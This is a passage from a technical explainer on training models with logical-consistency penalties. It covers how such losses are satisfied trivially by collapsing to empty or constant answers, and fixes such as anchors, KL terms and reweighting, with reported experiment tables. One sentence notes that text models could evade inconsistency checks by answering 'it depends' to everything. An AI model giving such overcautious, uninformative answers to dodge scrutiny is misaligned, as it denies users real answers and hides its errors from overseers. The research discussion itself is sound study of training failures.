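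This proves that a downhill path to zero always exists, but training doesn't have to follow it. In the rabbit example, raising the conclusion's probability, q, reduces the violation by the full change, while lowering the premise's probability, p, reduces it by only 0.85 times the change. If both answers could move freely, the penalty would raise q more than it lowered p.

The pull towards zero is clearest when a model can't tell the statements apart and gives them all the same probability c. The violation is (1 − r)c, which is lowest at c = 0. Suppose the correct answers average 0.50, every rule has probability r = 0.85, the task loss is squared error, and there is one constraint per question. Ordinary training would give c = 0.50, but adding the violation to the loss with a penalty weight of 1 would lower this to 0.425. Real models can distinguish many statements, but less well early in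 training and on hard questions.

With several premises, lowering all the probabilities sometimes makes the violation larger. Suppose one premise is certain, the rule is the second premise and has probability 0.90, and the conclusion has the correct probability of 0.90. Halving all three probabilities lowers the conclusion to 0.45 but the product of the premises to 0.225, which creates a violation where there was none. Setting every probability to zero would still satisfy the constraint.

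Shrinking the probabilities also improves any satisfaction score that uses a fixed tolerance. A model that answered 0.20 to everything would satisfy every product constraint within a tolerance of 0.25, because both sides would lie between 0 and 0.20. Nafar and colleagues used this tolerance for the constraints on intermediate facts in RuleBERT, so lower probabilities could account for part of the improvement they reported.

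### Penalizing the ratio instead

A penalty on the logarithms of the probabilities removes the reward for shrinking:

$$|\ln q - \ln p - \ln r|$$

This penalty is 0.53 both for answers of 1.00 and 0.50 and for answers of 0.50 and 0.25, because halving both answers leaves their ratio unchanged. For rules without exceptions, the product translation also depends only on the ratio q/p. The Łukasiewicz penalty, p − q, instead shrinks when both probabilities are halved.

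However, the ratio penalty doesn't discourage low answers either. It is zero for 0.59 and 0.50, and also for 0.01 and 0.0085. It also gives a lot of weight to differences that hardly matter. The pair 0.002 and 0.001 has the same penalty as 1.00 and 0.50, and when q is 0.001, the penalty's slope with respect to q is 1,000. A few statements to which the model rightly assigns very low probabilities could then dominate a training step.

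The penalty also can't handle a rule with the adverb "never", because zero has no logarithm. Adding a small constant inside the logarithms solves this but again rewards the model for shrinking its probabilities. If the developer adds 0.01 to both q and rp, the penalty is 0.52 for probabilities of 1.00 and 0.50, but only 0.21 for 0.01 and 0.005.

### How the semantic loss lowers the premise

For A → B, the semantic loss is −ln(1 − p(1 − q)). Its slopes with respect to the two probabilities are

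$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{1-q}{1-p(1-q)} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} = \frac{-p}{1-p(1-q)}$$

The first slope is positive unless q is 1, so training lowers the premise. The second is negative unless p is 0, so training raises the conclusion. Both have the same denominator, which means that the push on the premise is stronger exactly when 1 − q is greater than p, or

$$p + q < 1$$

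With p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the denominator is 0.73. The slopes are 1.23 for the premise and −0.41 for the conclusion, so the loss pushes the premise down three times as hard as it pushes the conclusion up. In the albatross example, the probabilities are 0.95 for "bird" and 0.40 for "animal". They add up to more than 1, so the loss pushes "animal" up harder than it pushes "bird" down.

Training a neural network adjusts the scores that the sigmoid turns into probabilities, not the probabilities directly, so the slopes are multiplied by p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). The ratio of the two pushes becomes (1 − p)/q, which is 7 for the same example. The dividing line is still p + q = 1.

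If training changed p and q directly, in tiny steps and with no other loss, each step would change them in the ratio −(1 − q) to p. This keeps p² − (1 − q)² constant, so we can calculate where p and q end up from where they start. If the premise starts at 0.3 and the conclusion at 0.1, the premise falls to 0 while the conclusion rises only to 0.15. From the albatross's probabilities, "animal" rises to 1 and "bird" falls to 0.74. These end points are the two kinds of zero-loss solution that van Krieken and colleagues identified for implications.

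A model's initial probabilities can therefore determine the result of training. If a premise and its conclusion are both true but the model initially gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, training on the loss makes it certain that the premise is false.

### Vacuous truth and implication bias

In logic, any rule with a false premise counts as true, or "vacuously true". For example, "If an albatross is a fish, it can drive" is vacuously true because an albatross isn't a fish. *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He, Dai and Li, 2022) uses the term "implication bias" for a model's tendency to satisfy rules by making their premises false.

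He and colleagues call a loss biased if, for some values of the conclusion, lowering the premise still increases the rule's degree of truth when the premise is already close to zero. Most of the translations they examine meet this definition, including Łukasiewicz's and the formula 1 − p + pq, which is also the probability inside the semantic loss. The Gödel translation given earlier doesn't push the premise down, but it still counts the rule as satisfied when the premise is zero.

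Lowering the probability of the premise is often the right correction. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) considers a model that reports a raven that isn't black, which conflicts with the rule that ravens are black. The object could be a black raven, something else that isn't black, something else that is black, or a real exception to the rule. Since the world contains far more non-black things than ravens, the model most likely mistook something else for a raven. The correction becomes harmful when it also affects the model's answers about real ravens.

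He et al. show this spillover with artificial data in which every object is a blue circle, a green square, a red triangle or a grey star. They trained a small network to predict colour and shape. The training data included the shapes but not the colours, and the only rule was either "blue things are circles" or "circles are blue". Both rules are true of the data. The network predicted the colours correctly at first, but after training with either rule it never predicted blue.

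The cause was the large number of objects that had nothing to do with the rule. Take the rule "blue things are circles", and suppose the model gives a green square a probability of 0.05 for "blue" and 0.02 for "circle". The semantic loss for this object is only 0.05, but its slope with respect to the probability of "blue" is 1.03, compared with 0.11 for a blue circle with 0.90 for both. Lowering "blue" is correct for the green square, but the same parameters also produce the answers for blue circles, so the many small corrections add up and lower "blue" for them too.

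With the rule "circles are blue", the network even got some of the shapes wrong. The premise of this rule is a shape, so the rule worked against labels that were in the training data. The failure can therefore occur even when the premise is labeled.

Something similar may have happened in the 2019 language-inference experiments, where larger weights on unlabelled sentences seemed to push the model towards "neutral". The rules in those experiments apply only when one sentence entails or contradicts another, so a model that always answers "neutral" satisfies them all by making their premises false.

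### A missing digit

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) devised a test that distinguishes the two ways of satisfying an implication in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from every 6 in a collection of handwritten digits and instead gave the model the rule that if a picture looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it shows a 6. The model could satisfy this rule by using it to learn what a 6 looks like, or by never classifying an upside-down picture as a 9.

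Takemura and Inoue (2026) call the second solution a constraint satisfaction shortcut in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. In July 2026 they published results for several methods, each trained on 10,000 examples. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Method | All digits read correctly | Upside-down 6 not read as 9 | 6 read as 6 |
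|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training without the rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Fuzzy-logic loss | 60.5 | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

Without the rule, the model got the premise right for 67 percent of the upside-down sixes, classifying them as nines, which is what they look like. With the semantic loss, it never classified them as nines and still didn't recognize a single 6. Takemura and Inoue explain that the model spread the probability it had taken from 9 over the other digits without concentrating it on any of them.

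The semantic loss also lowered overall accuracy by 12 points. A drop that large could mean the model had stopped recognizing ordinary nines too, since nines make up about a tenth of the pictures. When Takemura and Inoue removed the labels for 9 instead and reversed the rule, the semantic loss again produced nearly full satisfaction (99 percent) and no correct answers for the missing digit.

Takemura and Inoue's own method, which encodes the rules in a matrix, avoided most of the problem here but recognized only 42 percent of the sixes in a second collection of digits. Li, Liu and colleagues had reported 98.8 percent accuracy with a loss that tracks how each rule is satisfied. When Takemura and Inoue tested this method, it recognized no sixes, so its success may depend on details of the training.

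### Empty answers that each constraint allows

Low probabilities are only one way to satisfy the constraints trivially. For each type of constraint, the table lists the constant answers (the same probability for every statement) that satisfy it exactly.

| Constraint | Condition | Constant answers allowed | Are all zeros allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication | q ≥ p | any, including all zeros and all ones | yes |
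| Product rule with r below 1 | q = rp | 0 | yes |
| Negation | p + p′ = 1 | 0.5 | no |
| Exactly one of k outcomes | the probabilities add up to 1 | 1/k | no |
| Agreement across wordings | p = p′ | any | yes |

The form of the penalty can change this list. Under the semantic loss, constant answers of one half no longer satisfy an implication, since their loss is 0.29. For the rule that a picture shows exactly one of ten digits, giving each digit a probability of 0.10 satisfies the direct condition but has a semantic loss of 0.95. A model can still bring that loss to zero by giving the digit 3 a probability of 1 and every other digit 0, whatever the picture shows.

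Training has produced several of these solutions. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about medical images. Its developers first trained it only to give the same answer to different wordings of a question, hoping that it would also settle on the correct answers. Instead, it learned to give the same answer to every question. When they added an accuracy loss with the same weight as the consistency loss, the model again gave different answers to different questions. Giving accuracy less weight risked partly bringing the problem back, and giving it more made consistency improve less.

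Dragonevskiy combined a negation constraint with one requiring agreement between two question formats, and also trained on facts with known answers. In its first experiment, with four runs and a penalty weight of 1, the typical negation violation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the runs, the model did no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons, while models trained without the penalty averaged 95 percent. In some cases the answers collapsed to one half, which satisfies both constraints. In others they collapsed to values near 0 or 1 that were consistent with each other but didn't match the facts.

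Models that write text can also give the overcautious answers that Pres and colleagues warn about. If a model replied "it depends" to every question, inconsistencies in its answers would be hard to find.

### What remains after combining constraints

Each added constraint can rule out some uninformative answers. The negation constraint rules out giving every statement a probability of 0, and a product rule with r below 1 rules out giving every statement 0.5, so no constant answer satisfies both. But a model can still satisfy both by giving 0 to every plain statement and 1 to every statement containing "not". For the rabbit, "visits the lion" and "visits the mouse" would have probability 0, and their negations would have probability 1. The product rule holds because 0 equals 0.85 × 0. This model's answers depend only on whether a statement contains "not", which is the opposite of the fault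 in the Llama-2 model that ignored the word.

Adding more rules of logic can't completely solve the problem. Even if a developer writes down every valid rule about a set of statements, a model can satisfy them all by answering every question as if one of the permitted worlds were the real one. In the earlier example with "bird", "breathes" and "animal", two rules permitted five of the eight worlds, including the one where all three statements are false. Adding the three negated statements and their negation rules still leaves five worlds.

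Adding the reverse of each rule, such as "if it is an animal, it is a bird", would remove some of these worlds, but that rule is false, and the world where every statement is false still satisfies it. Constraints can determine the answers only if they leave a single world. General rules about birds don't establish whether a particular animal is a bird, so a known fact is also needed. For example, if the developer fixes the rabbit's premise at 1.00, the product constraint allows only 0.85 for the conclusion.

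### When known answers prevent the problem

Known answers can hold a premise in place if there are enough of them and the penalty is weak enough. Suppose the premise is true in every example, the model gives it the same probability p each time, and the conclusion stays at 0.10 because the model can't learn it. A share f of the premises have labels. With cross-entropy as the task loss and the semantic loss as the penalty, the average loss is

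$$-f\ln p - \lambda \ln(1 - 0.9p)$$

It is lowest at p = f/(0.9(f + λ)), or at p = 1 if that value exceeds 1. The table gives the resulting probability of the premise, which should be 1.00.

| Share of premises with labels | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Half | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| One in ten | 0.56 | 0.10 |

With one label for every ten premises, λ would have to be about 0.01 to keep the premise's probability at 1.00. This helps explain why the language-inference experiments needed such small weights when labels were scarce.

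When few premises are true, labels do less to prevent a model from giving every premise a low probability. If only 5 of 100 premises are true, a model that calls all of them false satisfies every implication and still gets 95 percent of the premises right. Its accuracy would hardly show that it had learned nothing about the cases where the rule applies, which are those with true premises.

Which statements have labels also matters. The exactly-one rule of Xu and colleagues raised accuracy when each digit had an average of ten labelled pictures. In the missing-6 test, the model didn't learn the 6, which had no labels, despite thousands of labels for other digits. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires argue that the semantic loss's bias towards certain answers doesn't carry over to training with some labelled data, where it is only added to the ordinary loss. Their argument seems too general,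 because the missing-6 test combined labelled and unlabelled data in this way and the shortcut still appeared.

He and colleagues tested how scarce labels affect accuracy on a task with photographs. Each of ten kinds of object stood for a digit, and the photographs came in groups that formed correct sums, such as 1 + 5 = 06. A fuzzy-logic loss based on 1 − p + pq gave about 19 percent accuracy with either eight labels per class or one. The semantic loss reached 73 percent with eight and 68 percent with one. Giving less weight to examples that barely broke a rule raised the fuzzy loss's accuracy to about 85 percent. Because only the weighting changed, this result supports the explanation that irrelevant examples were the main cause of the low accuracy.

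On a second task, the harm was small. The network had to name both the specific class and the broader group, with rules such as "a shark is a fish" linking the two. With ten labels per class, accuracy on the specific classes was 45.2 percent without the rules, 44.5 percent with the fuzzy loss and 43.1 percent with the semantic loss, though the last figure varied by several points between runs. With one label per class, all three methods scored about 23 percent. He and colleagues conclude that implication bias may do no harm if the rules are complete, labels are plentiful and the training method is robust.

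Incomplete rules can allow wrong answers that aren't empty. Takemura and Inoue trained models on pairs of digit pictures labeled only with their sums. The sums were 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A model that reads every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3 gets all four sums right, since 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. This is one of two wrong readings that fit the sums.

Training may not find the right answers even when the constraints permit no others. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, but the model trained with the semantic loss identified just 19 percent of the digits. After two more sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4, it reached 27 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for Takemura and Inoue's method.

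## Keeping the probabilities tied to the truth

A loss based only on logical rules can't separate correct answers from uninformative ones. The most direct fix is to add known answers to the training, but these are often scarce, so researchers have also tried rewarding confidence, keeping the model close to its original answers, and changing how the logical penalty treats each example.

### A confidence term instead of labels

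Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a way to read a model's knowledge without any labels. They left the language model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input and estimates whether a text is true. Each yes-or-no question supplied two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If the probe gives them probabilities p and p′, the loss is

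$$(p + p' - 1)^2 + \min(p, p')^2$$

The first term is the negation constraint, which a probe can satisfy by giving both texts a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues added the second, the confidence term, to exclude that solution, where it equals 0.25. The confidence term wouldn't be enough by itself, because it is also zero when both texts have probability 0. The sum of the two terms is zero only if one text has probability 1 and the other 0. Like the semantic loss, this sum penalizes uncertainty even when it is justified. For example, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 give a loss of 0.09.

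Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7 percent of the time. Swapping p and p′ leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which answer means "yes". Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

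Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, whether or not that feature relates to truth. For example, a probe has zero loss if it gives 1 and 0 to the two texts of every question with an even number of words, and 0 and 1 to the two texts of every question with an odd number.

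They also tested what probes detect in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. With an ordinary prompt, the probes separated positive from negative reviews well. When each prompt ended with a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many probes sorted the texts perfectly by that word. In a more realistic test, each prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. A method with no consistency term, which uses only the direction in which the activations vary most, gave similar answers, so the consistency term may have contributed little to the original success.

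The proof covers only which solutions the loss permits, so training might still find the truth, which may sometimes be the most prominent feature. But fine-tuning can reach a wrong solution in even more ways than training a probe can, because it can also change the activations.

A later method, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), gives consistency a smaller role. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another. The consistency rules prevent it from making the labels easy to predict by giving every item the same one. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart. What the model learned in pretraining ties the labels to the truth. Labels that followed Alice's opinion would presumably be just as consistent and predictable,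 so the criticism may still apply.

### Known answers for the constrained statements

A true-or-false label is more useful if its statement appears in a constraint, because the constraint can then determine the labels of other statements too. How many it determines depends on the constraint and on which statement is labeled.

| Constraint | Known answer | What the constraint then fixes |
|---|---|---|
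| Implication | the premise is true | the conclusion is true |
| Implication | the conclusion is false | the premise is false |
| Implication | the premise is false, or the conclusion is true | nothing |
| Negation | either statement | the other statement |
| Exactly one of k outcomes | one outcome is true | all the others are false |
| Exactly one of k outcomes | one outcome is false | nothing, if k is above 2 |
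| Product rule with one premise | the probability of either statement | the probability of the other |

For an implication, the useful labels are those that mark a premise as true or a conclusion as false. If a developer labels only true conclusions, the model can still give every premise a probability of 0.

When trained for consistency alone, the medical-image model from the previous section answered "Yes" to every question about a chest X-ray. Its developers stopped this by adding a cross-entropy loss on the correct answer for both wordings of each question, using 500 labelled pairs. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that the number of test questions whose answer changed with the wording fell from 23 to 7 out of 158. Accuracy fell from 84.2 to 82.3 percent, a difference of three questions.

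On a second collection of X-rays, from a different source, the model trained with both losses changed a smaller share of its answers than the original model (7.8 versus 13.6 percent) and was more accurate (69.4 versus 66.4 percent). Without a model trained on the labels alone, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the consistency term.

### A bettor's profit as the penalty

Dragonevskiy tested known answers more thoroughly, with a penalty based on betting. Suppose a model gives a statement 0.80 and its negation 0.50, and must accept bets at those prices. A bettor can sell it a ticket on each, collecting 1.30 in total. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out 1, so the bettor gains 0.30 whatever the truth is, or 0.15 per ticket. For a statement and its negation, the guaranteed profit is

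$$\frac{|p + p' - 1|}{2}$$

A second bet earns half the difference between the probabilities the model gives the same statement in two question formats, Russian with "yes" or "no" and English with "true" or "false". The penalty is λ times the profit from these bets.

The first experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for 1,000 steps. The control models trained only on the task loss, cross-entropy on real-world facts. The others trained on identical batches with the penalty added, with λ set to 1. Each version was run four times with different random seeds.

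The median violation of the negation constraint was 0.331 for the control models and 0.003 with the penalty. The untrained model's violation was 0.237, so learning the facts without the penalty had made the contradictions worse. But mean accuracy on new facts was 0.789 with the penalty and 0.862 without it.

These averages combine very different runs. In one run the penalty worked as intended, with a violation of 0.006 and an accuracy of 0.855 on facts and 0.975 on questions that chain comparisons together. Two others fell to chance on the chain questions and showed the two kinds of collapse described earlier: probabilities near 0.5 for everything, or probabilities near 0 and 1 that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

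Neither kind of collapse can have destroyed everything the model knew, because the reported spread between runs implies that accuracy on facts was at least about 0.70 in every run. But a probability of 0.52 for a true statement still counts as correct, so a model can keep a fair score on single facts while its probabilities become almost useless. The damage was clearer in the results on the chain questions.

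### Adding an anchor

The first experiment already had known answers in its task loss, but the task loss didn't directly cover all the statements in the bets. The second experiment added an anchor term for statements in the bets whose truth was known:

$$\mu\,(p - t)^2$$

Here t is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and μ is the anchor's weight. The squared difference is the Brier score. Dragonevskiy set μ to 0.5 and anchored each negation to 1 − t. Statements about invented people and objects had no anchor, because 0.5 is a reasonable probability for them.

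For a true statement and its negation, the anchor penalty is 0 if the model gives them probabilities of 1 and 0, 0.25 if it gives both one half, and 1 if it gives them 0 and 1. The penalty therefore rules out both kinds of collapse, to one half and to reversed answers, for the statements it covers. For other statements, it helps only if the model generalizes from the anchored ones.

A strong penalty can still override an anchor. Suppose a statement is true, but the model ignores the word "not" and gives the negation 0.90, which training can't change. If we leave out the task loss, the penalty alone pushes the true statement down to 0.10. With an anchor, the statement's probability settles at

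$$p = 1 - \frac{\lambda}{4\mu}$$

as long as this is above 0.10. With μ at 0.5, p is 0.50 when λ is 1 and 0.85 when λ is 0.3. Only the ratio of the two weights matters here, so raising the anchor's weight does as much good as lowering the penalty's.

A Brier anchor also has only a weak effect on answers that are already confidently wrong. If the model gives a true statement a probability of 0.01, the slope of the squared error with respect to the logit has a magnitude of about 0.02, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. A Brier anchor is therefore better at preventing a collapse into confident errors than at reversing one, so developers should include it from the start.

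The table shows results from the first two experiments and from a later test with the anchor alone. The negation column lists medians, and the format column lists average profits.

| Training | λ | μ | Runs | Negation violation | Format violation | Fact accuracy | Chain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: task loss only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 0.862 | 0.950 |
| First experiment: penalty | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.789 | 0.704 |
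| Second experiment: task loss only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 0.832 | 0.940 |
| Second experiment: penalty and anchor | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 0.848 | 0.914 |
| Second experiment: strong penalty and anchor | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.058 | 0.850 | 0.951 |
| Later test: anchor only | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.118 | 0.137 | – | – |

With the anchor and λ at 0.3, the model was almost perfectly coherent on negation and about as accurate on facts as the control. Dragonevskiy counted eight of the ten runs as stable. One of the remaining two had clearly deteriorated, and the other had a chain accuracy of 0.840, just below the required 0.85.

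Training with the penalty and anchor also reduced violations of a rule that wasn't part of the penalty: if A is larger than B and B is larger than C, then A must be larger than C. The average violation was 0.0036 in the untrained model, 0.020 after ordinary training, and 0.0015 with the penalty and anchor.

### How much of the improvement came from the anchor

The two experiments differed in more than the anchor. Dragonevskiy also lowered λ from 1 to 0.3, increased the number of runs from four to ten, and began choosing among saved copies of each model by the score described earlier (the error rate on validation facts plus the two violations).

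The lower λ can't be the whole explanation, because the anchored models with λ = 1 also did well. Their chain accuracy averaged 0.951, and the four runs varied too little for any of them to have collapsed.

Checkpoint selection is harder to rule out. Every version in the second experiment used it, but Dragonevskiy reports none for the first. If the unanchored runs collapsed late in training, selection might have avoided the collapse by returning to an earlier copy of the model. A version with the penalty and selection but no anchor would settle the question, but neither experiment included one.

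It might not have, because the selection score didn't include the chain questions, where the collapse was most visible. The collapsed runs also had few violations and were fairly accurate on facts, so their final copies might still have scored best. The validation facts seem to have been easy as well. In the reported training curves, the total score fell to 0.003, which requires an accuracy of at least 99.7 percent, while accuracy on the test facts averaged about 85 percent.

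Two of the four unanchored runs collapsed, while one of the 14 anchored runs clearly deteriorated. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine, even if the anchor and the other changes made no difference. The anchor is the most likely cause of the greater stability, mainly because it directly penalizes the two kinds of collapse that occurred, but the experiments don't prove it.

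The experiments provide even less evidence about accuracy. The anchored models scored 1.6 points higher on facts than their control, which is within the variation between runs. The control's accuracy differed by three points between the two experiments, although its loss was the same. The comparison also favours the anchored models, because the anchor gave them known answers for extra statements that the control didn't receive.

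Training with the anchor alone cut the negation violation from 0.282 to 0.118, because the anchor trains a statement and its negation towards opposite values. Adding the penalty reduced the violation by a further factor of about 80. The anchor alone didn't improve agreement between question formats, so all of that improvement came from the penalty. Dragonevskiy doesn't report the accuracy of the anchor-only models, so it's unclear whether adding the penalty makes answers more accurate than training on the extra known answers alone.

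### Results with other models and a learned bettor

The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different developer. Over six runs, accuracy on facts averaged 0.822 with the penalty and anchor and 0.776 without them. Five of the six runs were stable. The format violation fell from 0.125 to 0.061. The median negation violation fell from 0.086 to nearly zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076, so some pairs must still have contradicted each other badly.

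Dragonevskiy also tested these models on a negation they hadn't seen in training, a Russian phrase for "it is false that". The median violation was 0.0052 with the penalty and anchor, and 0.126 for the control. The 0.0052 was higher than the median on the familiar wording, so a small part of what the model learned was tied to that wording.

Results were less stable on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. With the same weights as before, the median negation violation fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed to an accuracy of 0.513 on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability requirement. The other two did well, scoring 0.789 and 0.829 on facts with almost perfect chain accuracy.

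A small retuning test then lowered λ from 0.3 to 0.15 in two runs and raised μ from 0.5 to 0.8 in two others. Both changes weaken the penalty relative to the anchor. None of the four runs collapsed, and accuracy was 0.76 to 0.80 on facts and at least 0.98 on chains. However, if a quarter of runs collapsed regardless of the settings, four runs in a row would still avoid collapse about 32 percent of the time.

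In another experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a small neural network had to find the profitable bets itself. It could divide its stake among eight bets, four of which were decoys that could never guarantee a profit. Given only the prices and surface features such as negation words, it learned to put 75 percent of its stake on the other four. The language model trained against it had a negation violation of zero and an accuracy of 0.836 on facts.

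Dragonevskiy counts this experiment as a success because it met every criterion set in advance. Chain accuracy wasn't among the criteria. It averaged only 0.735, about the same as before training, whereas ordinary training had raised it to 0.940. Anchoring a model to individual facts evidently doesn't guarantee that it keeps or gains the ability to combine them.

### Staying close to the original model

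A developer without labels can use the original model's answers instead. Pres and colleagues suggest, but don't test, training for consistency as a last step, with an extra term that limits how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour.

The usual term is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move further apart. The penalty is 3.0 for moving a statement's probability from 0.95 to 0, 0.83 for moving it from 0.95 to 0.5, and only 0.69 for moving it from 0.5 to 0. The term therefore penalizes changes to confident answers much more than changes to uncertain ones.

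Its effect is easiest to calculate in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. If β is the weight on the KL divergence, the best possible model gives each output a probability proportional to

$$\text{original probability} \times e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$$

Two outputs with the same reward therefore keep the original ratio between their probabilities. Suppose a model answers a question about a statement and one about its negation in a single reply, and the reward is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. Before training, the model says "yes" to the statement with probability 0.90 and, independently, "yes" to the negation with probability 0.40, so the reply "yes, no" has probability 0.54 and "no, yes" has 0.04. Training with a small β makes matching answers very rare but keeps this ratio of 13.5 to 1, so the two replies end up with probabilities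 of about 0.93 and 0.07.

Without the KL term, a model that always replied "no, yes" would earn the same reward. The term excludes this solution because the original model gave it a low probability. But the term preserves the original model's errors as well as its knowledge, so if the statement is false, the same training produces a model that is consistent and gives the wrong answer an even higher probability.

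Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, tested the formula on small networks trained on artificial sequences. Within each group of outputs that earned the same reward, the output the original network made most likely depended on the preceding text. Without the KL term (β = 0), training made the network produce the same output from each group, whatever the text. With β at 0.04 or more, the network's probabilities within each group stayed close to the original ones. For GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the switch between these two behaviors happened somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02. Many current training recipes set β to zero.

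These experiments didn't involve logical rules, but the networks always chose the same output regardless of the text, which resembles the collapse of the X-ray model. The collapsed networks still contained most of the information they had stopped using, and Li, Zheng and colleagues could read it from the activations almost as well as before. A model that gives empty answers after consistency training may therefore still encode the correct ones.

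### Giving less weight to improbable premises

Another approach changes the logical penalty itself. As the example with blue circles showed, the many objects for which a rule is irrelevant can together push its premise towards zero. He and colleagues reduce their influence. If s is the rule's degree of truth, 1 − p + pq, they begin with the loss

$$\ell = 1 - \log_2(1 + s)$$

for each example, and then combine the examples in one of three ways:

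- average only the losses that are at least as large as a threshold ε;
- average the squares of all the losses;
- square the losses below ε, leave the others as they are, and average the result.

The second method works because the slope of ℓ² is 2ℓ times the slope of ℓ. For the green square, with 0.05 for "blue" and 0.02 for "circle", the loss ℓ is about 0.036, so squaring it multiplies the slope by 0.07. For an object with 0.90 for "blue" and 0.10 for "circle", the loss is 0.75, so squaring it multiplies the slope by 1.5.

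He and colleagues treat a small loss as a sign that the premise is improbable. The loss is also small when the premise and conclusion are both probable, but these examples need little correction, so reducing their weight does no harm.

In the task where photographs formed correct sums, all three versions produced most of the large gain described earlier. They also held up better than the ordinary fuzzy loss when He and colleagues removed up to 60 of the 100 rules. The ordinary loss had done little harm in the task with sharks and fish, so there was almost nothing to gain. With ten labels per class, the new versions were about as accurate as a model trained without any rules.

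They also tried making every rule work in both directions, so that a conclusion could be true only if one of its listed premises was. This excludes some empty solutions, but it helped only when the list of rules was complete. When rules were missing, the reversed rules were false and accuracy fell.

Reweighting reduces the pressure to treat premises as false, but a model that gives every premise a probability of 0 still has zero loss. Reweighting also doesn't change which way each example pushes the probabilities, so the loss can still lower the probability of a true premise that starts low. It is therefore most useful when irrelevant examples cause the problem, and it can't replace known answers.

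### Recording how a rule is satisfied

Li, Liu and colleagues instead added variables that record which part of a rule the model is using to satisfy it. They rewrite "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q". Let a be the distance from making P false and b the distance from making Q true. The loss is

$$\min_{0 \le \tau \le 1} \; \tau a + (1-\tau) b$$

where τ, called a dual variable, is the weight on making P false. For rules joined by "and", the formula has a maximum instead, so that the rule furthest from holding gets the most weight. Training adjusts these variables gradually, alongside the model's parameters.

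In the test with the missing 6, P is "the upside-down picture shows a 9" and Q is "the picture shows a 6". Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1 for a picture of a 6, so that a is 0.7 and b is 0.9. With τ at 0.5, the loss pushes the probability of P down and the probability of Q up equally hard. The semantic loss nearly stops pushing Q up once P is improbable, but the push on Q in this loss depends on τ, so the model can keep learning Q even while the probability of P is falling.

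In the paper's own tests, accuracy was 98.8 percent with the rule and 89.4 percent without it. The model trained with this method recognized 97.7 percent of the sixes, while models trained with the five competing methods, including the semantic loss, recognized none. It also recognized 75.2 percent of the sixes in a second collection of digits. On a different task, reading handwritten formulas with few labels, the method raised accuracy from 57.4 to 65.1 percent and the share of outputs that obeyed a grammar rule from 64.0 to 82.4 percent.

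The formula doesn't guarantee this outcome. In the example, making P false is slightly easier than making Q true, so training will tend to increase τ. If τ reaches 1 before the model has learned to recognize a 6, training stops pushing Q towards true and the model ends up using the shortcut. The result may therefore depend on starting values and learning rates, which could explain why the method recognized no sixes when Takemura and Inoue tested it. A few labelled sixes would remove that dependence, because they would show the model which way to satisfy the rule.

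## Deciding whether accuracy has to be given up

In principle, a model can be consistent without losing any accuracy. Correct answers can't break a valid rule, and neither can the best possible probabilities. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of a group of statements were true and the model couldn't tell which, its best answers were 0.70 for each statement and 0.30 for each negation. The best answers to related questions are always frequencies like these, and frequencies obey the laws of probability. A model with the lowest possible task loss on every question would therefore have no violation, and penalizing the violation wouldn't change its answers at any penalty weight.

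Real models start from partly wrong answers, so it also matters whether making those answers consistent brings them closer to the truth. Mathematicians have proved that it does for one method of making them consistent.

### Moving to the nearest coherent probabilities

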